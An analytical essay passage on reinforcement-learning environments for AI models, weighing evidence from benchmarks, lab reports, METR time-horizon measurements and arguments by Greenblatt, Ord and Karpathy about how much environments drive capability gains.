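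The task demonstrates careful grading well, but the method would be harder to apply to other software. Much office software depends on the time, the network or what other users are doing, so two correct copies need not produce identical screens. Models may also remember parts of existing emulators from pretraining. Epoch AI raises this problem for MirrorCode, and it applies equally to the Game Boy Advance, which has popular open-source emulators. Mechanize does not present GBA Eval as a measure of general programming ability.

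### Replication without the handwork

Other researchers have tried to get both volume and quality by having AI agents build the replication tasks. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can rebuild a program when given a working copy and its documentation, but not its source code. No model in the original evaluation fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. *MindForge* (July 2026) turned open-source command-line programs into training environments of the same kind.

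*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) started with 30,459 code repositories and produced 1,648 environments. One agent got each original program running, and others wrote tests for its different parts. The pipeline rejected a test if the original program failed it, if repeated runs gave different results, if a dummy program could pass it, or if it checked too little. Each environment has about 400 tests, which ran an average of 73% of the program's code. The researchers acknowledge that a copy could pass every test and still behave differently on other inputs, so judging whether a copy matches the original is less clear-cut than the June essay implies.

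They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, to imitate another model's successful rollouts in these environments. Its average share of ProgramBench tests passed rose from 34.9% to 42.8%, but the share of programs on which it passed at least 95% of the tests fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the model alternated between writing code and reviewing it, with the original model scoring 55.7% and the trained one 56.3%. The environments may still be valuable for RL, which the researchers did not try, but these results do not suggest that volume alone will produce the leap Mechanize expects.

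DeepSeek had its own models build environments for both DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the Tencent and Fudan team produced 16,665 tasks with a largely automatic pipeline. Both examples count against Mechanize's August prediction that labs would move away from generated tasks. The leading American labs publish much less about their training data and may be following the founders' advice more closely.

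### Does variety lead to general ability?

The central claim of the June essay is that training on many different environments helps models with tasks they have never seen. DeepSeek tested a version of this claim with the 1,827 environments that its software generated for DeepSeek-V3.2. The tasks in these environments are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a three-day trip under rules about hotels, restaurants and budgets. On a sample of 50, GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time and DeepSeek's earlier model 12%.

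DeepSeek then ran RL on these tasks alone, and the model improved substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use. A version given RL only on coding and search did not improve on them. This suggests that extensive practice in two fields does not automatically carry over to others. However, part of the gain may come from the generated tasks' similarity to the benchmarks, since both require the model to call a set of software tools.

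Wang and colleagues used 10, 100 or 526 of their generated applications as environments to train a small model with RL, then tested it on benchmarks they had not designed the applications for. Training on 10 environments made the model much worse. Training on 100 improved it greatly, and training on 526 improved it further. This matches Mechanize's prediction, at least over this range.

After training on all 526 environments, a model with 8 billion parameters improved its score from 53.8 to 65.9 on a benchmark of calling software functions. It gained 26.7 points on the simplest of those tasks but only 1.1 on the hardest. On another benchmark, which uses real online tools, scores rose from 6.7% to 11.2%. Many of the environments had faults. When two language models reviewed 100 of them, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%, and they judged that the bugs made 12–14% of tasks impossible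 to complete.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from variety itself. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks to one environment, which helps a model within that environment, from adding environments with different rules. New environments usually bring new tasks, so a fair test would hold the total number of tasks constant.

Experiments with narrow training support the other half of Mechanize's argument, that skills from a few environments transfer poorly. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models in one environment and tested them in others. Most scores rose modestly, but training on BabyAI, a simple navigation game, cut one model's score in a simulated online shop from 28.6 to 10.3. *Gym-V* (2026) found a similar pattern with visual puzzles. Training on broad categories improved performance on other categories,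 while training on geometry alone made the model worse at some of them. Transfer between games that take many turns was rarer and less reliable, which matters because most paid work also takes many steps.

The evidence on professional work comes from supervised training. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* describes building workspaces from real files and training models to imitate good rollouts in them. A base model, which had not been through post-training, rose from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, a test of professional tasks such as writing reports. Some of that gain probably came from learning to work as an agent, since a similar-sized model that had already been through post-training improved only from 79.4 to 82.4.

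The same researchers tested the largest of Wang and colleagues' models, which scored 24.5 on GDPval. It started from an older and smaller base model, so the comparison is unfair, but the score still shows that 526 generated applications were not enough to make it good at office work. The researchers also found that models trained on thousands of varied tasks did better in the agent software that had produced their training examples, so part of what they had learned was specific to that software. On one benchmark, run in Claude Code, a model trained on rollouts from Claude Code scored 24.2, against 16.1 for a model trained on rollouts from a rival program, OpenClaw. On another benchmark, run in OpenClaw, the second model was ahead by 6.2 points.

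None of these experiments comes close to the scale in the June essay. Wang and colleagues trained on 3,315 tasks, which at ten minutes each is about 550 hours, or 23 days, of task-time. Mechanize has 6,000 years in mind. They also measured how well a model handles unfamiliar tools straight away, whereas the comparison with GPT-3 is about how quickly a model picks up a new task from a few examples.

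## How much of recent AI progress comes from better environments?

Researchers can test the effect of environments on a small model by varying them and keeping everything else the same, but frontier models don't allow such clean comparisons. A new frontier model may beat its predecessor because its developer pretrained it on more or better text, used more compute for RL, chose better and more varied RL tasks, or lets it compute for longer before answering. Environment vendors contribute directly only to the tasks. Their contribution is probably substantial, especially in coding, but there is too little public evidence to estimate it as a percentage.

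### Why the credit is hard to divide

Labs usually change several of these things at once and disclose little about any of them. The four also depend on each other. Extra RL compute helps only if there are enough tasks of the right difficulty. RL on hard problems teaches a model to reason at length, which helps only if the model has enough tokens to do so when it answers. Labs also put successful rollouts into midtraining, so a skill that a model learned in an environment can later look like the result of a better base model.

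Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of its four measures of progress had sped up, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. But heavier use of RL, long reasoning and more answer-time compute all arrived within the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on this kind of setup. A broad improvement in the models should have shown up there too, so the result suggests that the choice of training tasks matters. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI had about one year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

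### The case for RL and its tasks

Kourabi and Patel make the strongest claim for RL. By their analysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and more RL compute alone. This is an outside firm's reading of OpenAI's work, and "alone" is probably too strong, because they also describe OpenAI updating its models' knowledge through midtraining and guess that it uses 5 to 10 trillion tokens for this. They also say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from pretraining over the same period.

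Even if Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI kept the same base model, that rules out only one of the four explanations. The later models also had more RL compute, more tasks and more time to think. Kourabi and Patel credit environments more directly for the progress of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They believe access to environments from Surge played a huge part in those models' improvement, but they give no measurements.

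Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, gives much more detail. It describes a trillion-parameter model that had to develop its reasoning during RL, because Microsoft had not first trained it on any examples of step-by-step reasoning or on answers from other companies' models. The model's performance rose log-linearly over thousands of training steps, so each doubling of training added about the same number of points. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, 87.7% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

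This took a very large number of tasks. Microsoft collected more than 5 million science and mathematics problems and 160,000 competitive programming problems. For software engineering, it started with 102 million pull requests, of which 4.87 million had tests and a linked issue. An AI agent got 2.08 million of those running, and 265,617 passed the final checks, about eight times as many as Badertdinov and colleagues released in their second dataset. Another pipeline generated more than 150 environments for general tool use, with 130,000 tasks.

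Microsoft's results show that a lab can turn compute and a large supply of tasks into steady gains, but not how much the quality of the tasks mattered. During the science and mathematics run, the engineers switched to newer base models, fixed faults in the training system and raised the limit on the model's output from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the rising curve combines the effects of these three changes with those of the training itself. Because the curve is log-linear, each equal gain also requires twice as much training as the last.

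### Greenblatt's trend argument

In September 2025, Greenblatt argued in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that better environments could account for much of AI's progress without making it any faster. He was answering people who thought that labs had so far scaled up RL on poor environments, and that capabilities would jump once they had good ones.

Greenblatt replied that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend included them. A steady trend is made up of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and progress would slow without new ones. He counted at most two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning, beginning with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and perhaps generative pretraining, beginning with GPT-1.

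Greenblatt expected the net gain from better environments to be small even if labs had neglected them until 2025, because the people and money moved into environments would come from other work that was nearly as useful. He accepted that progress could exceed the trend if environments were a much better investment than everything else, but saw little public evidence for that.

Others suggested that AI systems would soon build good environments themselves and set off a rapid feedback loop. Greenblatt agreed that this could speed up progress but expected it to happen gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone. He guessed that engineers need a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments. To build one mostly alone, a model might need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, and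 he expected models to reach that level in about three years.

Commenters disputed that the trend already accounts for everything. One pointed out that labs are short of people and of capacity to test ideas, so a valuable improvement can go unused for a long time. Another noted that Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's earlier chatbots and Google more than two years, and inferred that labs might not do RL well until 2026 or 2027. A third thought the trend was too noisy and short to rely on. On Redwood Research's blog, a reader argued that Greenblatt gave too little weight to AI-built environments, which DeepSeek and Microsoft were both using in training by 2026.

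### What METR's measurements add

Greenblatt's trend is the growth in time horizons, which METR measures mainly on software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do the tasks to establish how long each one takes. METR then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. This is a measure of task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

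*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Greenblatt had extrapolated to month-long tasks in three years. If a month is about 170 working hours, that requires 6.2 doublings from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or one every 5.8 months. The table applies several doubling rates to the 15 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025.

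| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Horizon expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 10 hours |
| 5.8 months | Greenblatt's three-year extrapolation | 14 hours |
| 4.4 months | Greenblatt's figure for 2025 up to August | 24 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 report | 41 hours |

The reported 27 hours is about twice what Greenblatt's extrapolation implies, but close to the 24 hours implied by the faster 135-day doubling time he had already calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His forecast was therefore too slow, but his argument that better environments would not push progress above its current pace held up much better. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 Redwood Research post, also describes several new models as beating expectations.

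These comparisons are rough, partly because METR changed its tasks in between. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

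Doubling the length of task an AI can complete is also not equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. The growth since GPT-5 has been in the steeper range above 30 minutes, so the flat stretch does not explain it.

Faster growth doesn't prove that environments caused it, because compute for RL and inference also grew over the same period, and AI systems took over more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the last of these. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work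 probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of that work was building environments.

Growth in RL compute is another possible explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put that growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because labs could not keep expanding RL so quickly once it took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

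The types of task on which models improve are better evidence about the effect of environments than the overall speed of improvement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of task that models complete with an 80% success rate. It finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company, and 41 times Google's.

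This pattern could arise because tasks with automatic graders are driving progress, or because well-specified tasks are simply easier. Models are improving at judgement too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below" it.

### How much a model can learn from a score

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that RL can improve models as broadly as pretraining did. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information each method can give a model per token. In pretraining, every token of text shows the model whether its prediction was right. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it receives a single result.

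| Training | Most a model can learn per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 16 bits |
| Pretraining, for most of the run | about 3 bits |
| RL with rollouts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| RL with rollouts of 1 million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A less surprising result carries less information. For a task with pass rate *p*, the average is:

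bits per rollout = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This gives 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, but only 0.14 bits at 2%, the minimum pass rate that some buyers accept. Microsoft trained only on problems that its model solved between 10% and 80% of the time, where each rollout gives about 0.5 to 1 bit.

One step of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run used about 25,000 rollouts of 100,000 tokens each, so 2.5 billion tokens yielded at most 25,000 bits of information. At 3 bits per token, the same amount of pretraining text would yield 7.5 billion bits.

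Ord calls these figures upper limits on what a model could learn. Graders that give partial credit can convey more than one bit, and some bits are worth far more than others. For example, whether a program works is always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is nearly worthless. Labs can also get more out of each result by training on successful rollouts as text. Microsoft repeatedly did this with about a million of its model's own rollouts, which let it transfer skills learned through RL to a newer base model.

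The low yield of each rollout also strengthens Mechanize's case for careful work on graders.

Ord argues that RL succeeds by producing great depth in the areas labs choose, at the expense of breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. The transfer experiments described earlier had more encouraging results than the Atari work when the training tasks were varied, though the gains were uneven.

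### Environments without RL

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X in August 2025 that he was optimistic about environments and pessimistic about RL specifically. In his view, environments let a model act and see the consequences, which it can't do by imitating experts, and they are useful for testing as well as training. But he distrusts reward functions, the rules that turn behaviour into a score, and doubts that people learn intellectual skills through RL.

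In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, Karpathy criticized RL for spreading one final score over everything the model did. If a model takes several wrong turns and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the wrong turns too. Microsoft's method does this by giving every token in a rollout the same credit. Averaging over many rollouts removes some of the error but requires more compute. Karpathy expects better methods to replace RL, such as having a model write down lessons from experience and later absorb them into its weights. If that happens, a realistic clone of an office application would still be useful, but tasks chosen for their pass rates might lose much of their value.

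### Human expertise or general methods?

If Ord is right about breadth, labs will have to fund progress one field at a time. Better coding environments would do little for tax advice or medicine, and each field would need experts to write tasks and check the grading. Mechanize's "GPT-3 moment" would remove the need for this field-by-field work, because a model with broad enough training could learn a new field from a few examples.

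Greenblatt's argument is compatible with heavy spending on experts, but he treats that spending as one of the things needed to keep progress on trend. He also thinks better ways of making environments may matter more than larger budgets. If RL compute or AI-run research explains most of the recent acceleration, chips and automated pipelines matter more than hired specialists. On Karpathy's view, the largest gains may require a new learning method, which would make the environments labs own by then more productive.

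The answer probably differs by field. In coding, AI agents can already do much of the work of making tasks, as they did for Microsoft. In law and medicine, someone who knows the work still has to decide what a good answer looks like.
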